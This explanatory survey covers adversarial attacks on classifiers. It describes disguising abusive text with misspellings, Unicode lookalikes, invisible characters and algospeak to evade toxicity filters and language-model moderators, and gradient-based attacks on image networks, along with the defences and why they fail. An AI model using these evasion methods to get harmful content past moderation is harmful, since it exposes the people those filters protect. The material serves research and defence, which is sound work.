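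A character-level model works from single letters or short runs of them, so a misspelling removes less of the information it uses. The three-letter runs in "idiot" are "idi", "dio" and "iot", and "idiiot" still contains the first and last.

Google later rebuilt Perspective this way. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single model for many languages that has no fixed vocabulary of words or fragments. It reports that the model beat strong alternatives in a range of tests, including one on text that people had disguised but could still read, and that Google deployed it. The design came from *Charformer* (2021), in which character-level models did better than a subword model on two standard collections of toxic comments. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

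### Missing spaces and the word "love"

Gröndahl and colleagues tested how much reading text character by character helps a detector. They attacked seven hate-speech detectors, two character-based and five word-based, with automatic alterations that needed no feedback from the detector. The table gives F1 scores for one detector of each kind. F1 combines the share of hate speech a detector catches with the share of flagged text that is hate speech, and a perfect detector scores 1.

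| Alteration | Character-based detector | Word-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Two letters swapped in each longer word | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Numbers in place of similar letters | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| A space added inside each word | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 10 to 50 common words added | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Removing the spaces turns a whole comment into one long unknown word, so a word-based detector gives all such comments the same label, regardless of their content. In case that label was "hateful", Gröndahl and colleagues also added the word "love", which is rare in hate speech. The detection scores of all five word-based detectors fell to 0.01 or less, while those of the two character-based detectors fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. The Perspective scores of all nine sample comments also fell to 37% or less. Text without spaces is tiresome to read,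 but that may not deter a determined abuser.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the character-based detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments and the others on tweets. Gröndahl and colleagues found that the training data strongly affected how well a detector resisted attack.

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) found the opposite ranking. The attack targeted models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, trying every permitted one-letter change until one altered the classification. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% for a word-level model, from 70.3% to 32.6% for a character-level model, and from 90.3% to 45.8% for BERT, a widely used subword model.

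The two findings are compatible. A word-level model replaces nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" with the same unknown token, so if one misspelling fails, the next will probably fail too. A character-level or subword model receives each misspelling as a different input, which gives the attacker another chance. Using character-level input therefore helps against an attacker who misspells at random, as in the tests by Gröndahl and colleagues, but can hurt against one who can test each misspelling.

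### Characters that look the same or don't show at all

An attacker can also change the characters without visibly changing the text. Unicode assigns different numbers to the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", although most fonts draw them identically. It also includes characters that take up no space and codes that control the direction of writing. A tokeniser works from the numbers, so two comments that look identical on screen can produce very different tokens.

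Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested four kinds of hidden change:

- Invisible characters, which can split a word or add unknown tokens.
- Lookalike letters, which turn a familiar word into a rare or unknown one.
- Reordering codes, which display text in a different order from the one in which the computer stores it. In one example, a reader saw account number 1234, but the stored digits were 4321, and a translation program put 4321 in its French version.
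- Deletion codes, which hide extra letters from the reader but leave them in the text that the model processes.

"Bad Characters: Imperceptible NLP Attacks" tested hidden changes to text against eight models from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, covering translation, toxic-comment detection and three other language tasks. One hidden change made vulnerable models significantly worse, and three made most of them useless. Up to five lookalike characters, reorderings or deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxic-comment detector by as much as 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on it, probably because its tokeniser discards them. In one example, deletion codes lowered the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2%.

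These were query attacks. Boucher and colleagues allowed the attacker unlimited queries, and for most models the search program used up to a few hundred per sentence. Hiding the model's scores would hardly have helped. Against a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, the attack produced the attacker's chosen answer up to 80.0% of the time with the scores and 79.6% with only the model's verdict.

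Deletion codes are the least practical of the four, because most programs drop the hidden letters when someone copies the text. Invisible and lookalike characters are more likely to survive transfer. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that both arrived intact in text messages and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

### Correcting the spelling

Pruthi and colleagues tried to correct misspellings before the text reached the classifier. Their word-recognition model predicts each intended word from the surrounding words and the first, last and middle letters of the word as typed. It ignores the order of the middle letters, so swapping two of them has no effect. If it can't recognise a word, the most robust version replaces it with a neutral word such as "a", so that the attacker can't pass an odd string of letters to the classifier.

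| | BERT alone | BERT with word recognition |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.3% | 88.3% |
| One letter changed | 45.8% | 75.0% |
| Two letters changed | 24.6% | 68.0% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy against one-letter changes to only 47.0%, because the model didn't learn to handle misspellings of new words. An ordinary spelling checker reached 67.0%.

The word recogniser lowered accuracy on unaltered film reviews by only two percentage points. In a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, it lowered accuracy by five points because it changed names that were already right. A comment filter might lose more accuracy, since comments are full of usernames and slang, and the recogniser would replace a new insult it didn't know with the harmless word "a". The attacker in these tests also couldn't remove spaces or use lookalike letters.

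Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users whose comments repeatedly fail the filter. That would slow someone who tests misspellings on the site itself, but Perspective's public demonstration page let people find one that worked before they posted anything.

### Cleaning up the characters

Text normalisation converts different encodings of the same visible text into one standard form. It can delete invisible characters, replace lookalikes with the usual letters and put reordered text back into the order a reader sees. This takes little computation and needs no retraining, but Boucher and colleagues call compiling a complete list of lookalikes "a daunting task" because Unicode is so large.

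Normalisation can also damage ordinary writing in other languages. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) notes that one of the invisible characters keeps apart two letters that would otherwise join. Persian writers need it inside everyday words, so deleting it misspells them. The direction codes exist for text that mixes scripts such as Arabic and English. Replacing Cyrillic letters with their Latin lookalikes turns the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, into "cop". A website can publish the original and clean only the copy it sends to the filter, but the filter would still misread these users' comments and make more mistakes on them than on comments in English.

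Converting only words that mix alphabets would leave ordinary Russian unchanged, but an attacker could evade this rule with an English word that can be spelled entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes.

### Reading the text as an image

A more general defence is to draw the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so that the model gets roughly what a person would see. Boucher and colleagues tried this on a translation model, and it stopped every attack with invisible characters, reorderings or deletions and most of those with lookalikes. The OCR software sometimes misread unaltered text, which lowered the model's normal translation score by 6.2%. OCR also adds computing time to every message, a serious problem for a service with hundreds of millions of requests a day. It doesn't protect against visible misspellings such as "idiiot", which remain in the image.

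### Language models as moderators

Large language models, which have read huge amounts of badly spelled text, often cope better with simple misspellings. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and disguised up to five important words in each, using seven methods. GPT-4o mini still recognised more than 80% of the statements as misinformation when five words were misspelled, but it missed 80% of them when four words were replaced with code words.

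Models do worse in writing systems that offer more ways to disguise a word. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Chinese comments with altered characters. The character 加, for example, can be split into its parts, 力 and 口, or imitated with the Japanese characters カ and ロ. Two people who saw the altered characters without context identified 99% of them correctly.

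The alterations raised the models' miss rate on harmful comments by 6.1 percentage points, and by 12.5 points when they covered the whole comment. The rate at which the models wrongly flagged other comments rose by 4.7 points. Of the decisions that were correct for the original comments, 24.3% became wrong. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, so many wrong decisions must also have become right, and the drop in accuracy understates how inconsistent the models were. Some of this inconsistency may reflect unclear cases, since the people who labelled the comments often disagreed at first.

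Warning the models about disguised characters helped only slightly. With imitated characters, it raised the share of correct decisions that stayed correct from 76.2% to 77.6%. Showing the text as an image raised that share to 80.7% for imitated characters but lowered it from 83.6% to 78.1% for split characters. The image tests covered only the ten models that accept images, so comparisons between the image and text results are approximate.

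Training on disguised text can help much more. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, trained a small multilingual classifier on ordinary Korean comments. Its F1 score (out of 100) was 95.06 on ordinary comments and 53.66 on disguised ones. After training on disguised comments, it scored 96.30 on ordinary comments and 89.57 on disguised ones. However, the same rules produced the disguises in both the training and test data, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would handle new kinds of disguise.

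A spam filter can treat "v1agra" as a sign of spam. Wang and colleagues warn moderators not to treat unusual writing in comments the same way, because people also mix scripts, write in dialect and play with typography for harmless reasons.

### Coded spelling on social media

Users of social platforms have developed their own disguises for words, such as "unalive" for "kill", called algospeak. Fillies and colleagues define it as language that people alter so that readers still understand it but automated moderation is less likely to detect it. The practice predates the term, and *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) cites a 2015 study of Chinese activists who replaced censored keywords on the social network Weibo with words that sounded the same. This worked against software that looked for exact keywords, and it shows that people also evade filters for reasons other than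 abuse.

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) provides evidence that coded spelling sometimes works on current platforms. It describes a user of the gaming platform whose message the filter had blanked out. The user resent it in short pieces, with a symbol in place of one letter, and it got through. But individual successes can't show how often the method works. Users usually don't know how a platform's filter treated a post, so they may credit a code word when the post would have stayed up without it.

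The experiment by Fillies and colleagues suggests that the most effective disguises are also the hardest to understand. On average, it took 2.7 code words to get half of the statements past GPT-4o mini. But the same model could work out the original wording in only 40% of cases with a single code word, while it recovered most misspelled words. The experiment used language models instead of human readers, and a community that already shares a code would understand it much better. Once a code word is widely known, however, moderators can also learn it and add it to the filter's training data.

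## Image changes too small to see

A hidden character in a comment changes what the model receives without changing what people see. Images offer many more ways to do this. A neural network receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three brightness values for each pixel, and an attacker can change every one of them by too little for the eye to notice. Few real attackers need their changes to be this hard to see, but the best-known attack methods came from research on images, as did most attempts to explain why such attacks work.

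A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck", and the network's prediction is the class with the highest score.

### The nearest image with the wrong label

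Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked how little they had to change an image to get a particular wrong answer. Security researchers had already used gradients to get malicious PDF files past detectors, but here the targets were deep networks for recognising digits and photographs. The problem to solve was

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r) = l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

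Here $x$ is the original image, $r$ is the change, $f$ is the network and $l$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. The size of the change, $\|r\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all $m$ pixel values. The last condition keeps every value between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), so the result is still an image.

Solving this exactly is too hard for a neural network, so they minimised a combination of two quantities instead:

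$$c\,\|r\|_2 + L(x+r,\,l)$$

The loss $L$ is small when the network gives the wrong label $l$, and $c$ sets how much the size of the change counts. If $c$ is too large, the search barely changes the image and the attack fails. If $c$ is too small, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues ran a standard gradient-based search for each of several values of $c$.

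"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reports that a barely visible change caused a misclassification for every image tried, on every network. For AlexNet, a leading network for photographs at the time, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

### Altered images that fool other networks

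The attack needs the network's parameters, so it would be less of a threat if each altered image fooled only the network it was made for. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had layers of different sizes, on one half and network C on the other. Then they altered test images to fool A and gave them to all three networks. The table shows how often each network misclassified the altered images.

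| Change to the test images | A | B (same half) | C (other half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Made to fool A, average size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Networks A and C shared no training images. The smallest changes that fooled A barely affected C, but the enlarged ones fooled C 43% of the time. For other pairs of networks trained on different halves of the data, the rate ranged from 22% to 50%. A transfer attack is therefore more likely to succeed if the attacker makes the changes somewhat larger than needed to fool the substitute network.

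### Many small changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster attack by starting from the simplest kind of score, the weighted sum. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. Changing input $i$ by $\eta_i$ shifts the score by $w_i\eta_i$. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. Every input then contributes $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so the total shift is

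$$\max_{|\eta_i|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_i w_i\eta_i = \varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, each input contributes only 0.001 to the shift. The contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to 0.001 times the number of inputs. If the attacker picked the signs of the changes at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be 0.001 times the square root of the number of inputs.

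| Number of inputs | Shift in the worst direction | Typical shift with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 150,528 | 150.5 | 0.39 |

This is why a network can withstand random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the sign of each change. The example may overstate the growth in the worst-case shift, because it keeps the weights at 0.1 however many inputs there are, and a real model with more inputs may have smaller weights. But even if the weights are divided by the square root of the number of inputs, the worst-case shift still grows as inputs are added. When the weights are all the same size, whatever that size is, the ratio between the two columns is the square root of the number of inputs, about 32 in the first row and 388 in the second.

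A neural network isn't a weighted sum, but close to any one image it behaves roughly like one, with the gradient in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method applies the same trick to the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, and $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. The attacker computes this list once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

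Goodfellow and colleagues changed how the network GoogLeNet classified a photograph by using an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST they used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, a change that people can see but that leaves the digits easy to read. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

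### Taking more than one step

The gradient at the original image is reliable only nearby, so one large step may miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$. If a step leaves a pixel value more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the limit. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the limits and can repeat the search from other starting points.

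A search like this could easily get stuck at a point where no small step helps, even if a much better attack exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by running the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at widely separated points with similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. A rare point with a far higher loss could still exist, but the experiment suggests that gradient searches are unlikely to find it.

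Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the original problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label. They improved the quantity that the search minimises:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$, $t$ is the class the attacker wants, and $\delta$ is the change. If "panda" scores 9 and the target "ostrich" scores 4, the bracket equals 5, and the attacker searches for a change that brings it down to 0. With $\kappa$ set to 3, the search continues until "ostrich" leads by 3. A larger lead needs a larger change, but the result is more likely to fool other networks too.

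The attack depends heavily on using the scores instead of the probabilities that the network calculates from them. When the network gives nearly all the probability to one class, the probability of the target class is almost zero and hardly changes when the image changes slightly. In their tests, the gradient of a loss based on probabilities was about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search was therefore about a million times too large by the end, when the search needed to keep the image change small. The scores change much more steadily, so a single value of $c$ works throughout.

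They also replaced each pixel value with $\tfrac12(\tanh w_i + 1)$ and searched over $w_i$. This expression always lies between 0 and 1, so the search can't produce an invalid image.

Carlini and Wagner compared attacks on Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The table shows how often each attack succeeded and, when it did, the average limit on the change to any pixel value. One brightness step is about 0.004. The table uses the version of their attack that minimises the largest change to any value instead of $\|\delta\|_2$.

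| Attack | Any wrong label | A randomly chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 100%, 0.004 | 2%, 0.064 |
| Gradient sign, many steps | 100%, 0.004 | 99%, 0.01 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.006 |

A one-step attack is enough for an attacker who will accept any wrong label, but it almost never produces a specific one. For a detector with only two labels, harmful and harmless, the two goals are the same because each input has only one wrong label. Carlini and Wagner developed an attack that could produce any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, and it took no more than a few minutes per image. A defence called defensive distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their attack succeeded against it every time.

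### Are neural networks too linear?

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are like the rational numbers, so rare that a random test never hits one, yet close to every image. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving an image steadily in the direction of the gradient signs. Once the network's answer became wrong, it stayed wrong for much of the remaining distance, so the errors fill broad regions rather than isolated points.

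"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums, a design engineers prefer because it is easy to train. The one-step attack works even though it treats the network as linear, which fits this explanation. The same attack raised the error rate of a linear classifier for telling threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%. By contrast, a network whose response fades with distance from a learned template was wrong on 55.4% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%. Averaging twelve networks hardly helped (the error rate was still 91.1%), which is evidence against the idea that the vulnerability comes from quirks of individual networks.

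Linearity could also explain transfer, since networks trained for the same task may learn similar weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the template network.

Later measurements fit the linear explanation less well. Mądry and colleagues found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which can't happen if the network is linear throughout the region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) mapped the pieces on which a network is exactly linear. The original image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation.

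That conclusion seems too strong. A curve made of many short straight pieces can still be nearly straight overall, and the number of pieces doesn't determine how sharply it bends. Carlini and Wagner measured the target class's score along the path from the original image to the adversarial one and found a correlation above 0.9 with a straight line. Near-linearity explains well how tiny changes add up, but it doesn't explain why networks give weight to patterns people can't see.

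### Patterns that are useful but invisible

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, suggest that networks use these patterns because they really do help to identify objects. They call any measurable pattern $f(x)$ in an image a feature. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and each feature scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

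$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. An attacker can then reverse the ones that aren't robust.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked mislabelled to people. For each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, they picked a new class at random, changed the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. The new network got 63.3% right, though it should have done no better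 than chance, which is 10%, if the changes were meaningless.

The changes might have made the pictures look very slightly more like their new classes. To address this, the researchers made a second version in which they gave every class the label of one particular other class, so that all the dogs, for instance, were labelled "frogs". A network that learned from the visible content would classify a real dog as a frog and fail the test. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test pictures correctly.

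| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine broad ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class shifted to another | 43.7% | 64.4% |

This is strong evidence that adversarial changes contain real information about the classes. It also counts against explaining them purely as overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its training sample, because such accidents wouldn't help a new network classify new photographs. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had proposed an overfitting explanation, in which the boundary between two classes tilts until it runs close to the images.

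The idea also explains transfer, because networks trained on similar data would learn the same useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

But invisible features can't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also disputes how useful the features are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations of images from them alone. An attacker, however, only needs the features to help with one classification task, which is a weaker standard.

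### Concepts that overlap inside the network

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause in how networks store information. A network often has to represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions, so it can't give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others. The directions overlap, and activating one concept slightly activates others. Researchers call this superposition. If $a_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, the network's reading for concept $j$ is

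$$a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other concepts, and it stays small in ordinary images because few concepts are active at once. But suppose "ostrich" overlaps with 50 other concepts by 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who shifts each of the 50 by 0.1, up or down to match the sign of its overlap, raises the ostrich reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 without adding anything that looks like an ostrich. This is the same arithmetic as for pixels and weights, but it happens inside the network.

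In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on small artificial networks that had to represent 6 to 90 classes in a third as many dimensions. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps alone and compared it with the one projected gradient descent found. The two attacks pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is identical and random changes score 0. As they made the networks' internal arrangements more alike, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%.

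Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further than Stevinson and colleagues and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed how robust the network was, and training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they showed only that training for robustness changed the amount of superposition, which doesn't establish that superposition made the network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but don't claim that it is necessary. The linear digit classifiers give a reason not to claim necessity, because they are vulnerable even though they have no hidden layer in which concepts could overlap.

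### Is every class close to every image?

Other explanations rely on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. For some simple data distributions, mathematicians can prove that the boundary of the region a classifier gets wrong must pass close to most inputs. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain adversarial examples in real images, because researchers have trained reasonably robust networks on the same image datasets.

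A newer version of the idea concerns what networks learn rather than what is possible. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examined the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values. By one measure, real photographs of a class vary in only about 10 independent ways, but the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to the class varied in about 3,060. Most of these images look like noise to people. A region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to almost any point, so a picture of a dog is almost always close to an image that the network classifies as a cat.

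If this is right, networks that accept a narrower range of images should be harder to fool. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found this pattern, although even the most robust ones accepted far too wide a range. They found the accepted images by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident. If a small change is enough to make the network confident, the resulting images will be almost as varied as the noise they started from. A high measured dimension may therefore partly reflect the fact that small changes work, which it is meant to explain.

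### Ordinary errors in noisy images

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples need no special explanation. As expected, networks misclassify some images when random noise is added, and it follows that there are also errors very close to the clean image.

Suppose someone adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The noisy copies lie about $0.1\sqrt{3072} = 5.54$ from the original. Suppose also that the network gets 1% of them wrong and that the boundary of the error region is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across it. That part is a single normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The boundary must therefore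 be at a distance of

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = 0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of 1% at a distance of 5.54 implies an error more than 20 times closer.

Real boundaries aren't flat, but most of the nearest errors that Ford and colleagues found in several networks were about as far away as this formula predicts. They also use a theorem that holds for error regions of any shape. It implies that if a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. A flat boundary puts errors as far from the noisy copies as the theorem allows, so a network can move them further away only by misclassifying fewer copies.

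The theorem applies to noisy images, though, not to the clean image they are made from. Networks that make errors on noisy images usually also make errors on images close to the clean one, but this has only been observed, not proved, and there is an exception. One MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist small changes did so without getting better at handling noise.

Even where the link is exact, the attacker's errors are not ones that random noise would ordinarily produce. In the example, random noise with a total length of 0.23 would need a component 55 standard deviations above its average to reach the boundary. That will never happen by chance, but an attacker who follows the gradient reaches the boundary every time. Szegedy and colleagues found the same gap in their digit networks. Random noise of size 0.06 raised network A's error rate from 2% to 2.2%, while chosen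 changes of about the same size raised it to 100%.

Making the network more accurate in noise also gives only limited protection. With a flat boundary, reducing the error rate a thousandfold, from 1% to 0.001%, would move the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.43, so the attacker would need a change less than twice as large.

Ford and colleagues write that errors on corrupted images "already imply that our models are not secure". An attacker who doesn't mind visible noise can keep trying noisy copies without computing a gradient, as the spammer did with 300 variants of an advertisement.

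## Attempts to make image classifiers robust

Making a network more robust to random noise only slightly increases the size of the smallest change that causes an error, so most defences directly target changes an attacker would choose. Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues put into its modern form in 2017, is the best tested of these. Many other defences did well in their designers' own tests but failed completely once someone built an attack for them.

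### Training on the worst change

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner part of each training round, the training program keeps the parameters fixed and uses projected gradient descent to search for the worst permitted change to each image in a small batch. In the outer part, it keeps those changes fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. The adjusted network has different weak points, so the program searches again for the next batch.

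The worst change to an input depends on the model's parameters, but the outer step treats it as fixed when updating them. Danskin's theorem shows that this is harmless if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but in practice the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

Mądry and colleagues found that the inner search, which finds the adversarial examples used in training, has to be strong. Networks trained on large one-step changes learned to recognise those particular changes and had no resistance to attacks with many steps. The network also has to be large, because it needs a more complex boundary between classes to keep each image's whole neighbourhood on the correct side, not just the image itself. Some small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same class.

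For CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The table shows the trained network's accuracy.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Transfer from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| Transfer from a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| White-box, one step | 56.1% |
| White-box, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box, 20 steps | 45.8% |

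This was a large improvement over an ordinary network measured by Salvatore and colleagues, which classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but none under attack with the same limit.

But adversarial training requires more computation and lowers accuracy on unaltered images, known as clean accuracy. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a ten-step inner search makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation. In the network of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered images from 4.8% to 12.7%. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that networks rely on patterns that are useful but easy to reverse, this loss makes sense, because adversarial training discourages the network from using those patterns and so leaves it with less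 information. A similar rise in errors would be unacceptable in a malware scanner, which checks mostly harmless files.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Defensive distillation seemed to offer robustness much more cheaply. It relies on the formula that turns a network's scores $Z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$, called the temperature, is normally 1. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and then sets $T$ back to 1. Suppose $T$ is 100 during training and the second network learns to make "dog" about 148 times as probable as "cat". Since 148 is about $e^5$, the score for "dog" must exceed the score for "cat" by about 500. With $T$ back at 1, the probability of "cat" is about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$, which the computer rounds to zero.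 The gradient of the loss also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient never changes the image. Distillation had not removed the network's errors, and the attack by Carlini and Wagner found them by using the scores instead of the probabilities.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference that their designers had presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Attacks built for those seven broke six completely, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partly, leaving 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 47%, close to the original result.

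The seven defences hid the gradient in three ways, and each had a remedy. Some included a step with no useful slope. Rounding every pixel value to the nearest tenth is a simple example: a change from 0.52 to 0.53 has no effect on the output, so the slope is zero. But the rounded image $g(x)$ looks almost the same as $x$. The attacker can therefore run the complete defence to get its output but pretend, when calculating slopes, that the rounding step isn't there:

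$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

Here $f$ is the network and $\hat x$ is the current image. The gradients are slightly wrong, but following them for many steps still leads to a misclassification.

Other defences altered the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient was different each time. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random alterations. The remaining type passed the image through a long loop of calculations, which made the gradient vanish or become enormous. The attacker can skip the loop by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

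Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences, chosen to cover a wide range of ideas. They broke every one at least in part, and found that most added no robustness at all. The thirteen weren't chosen at random, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but the researchers didn't leave out any defence because it was hard to break.

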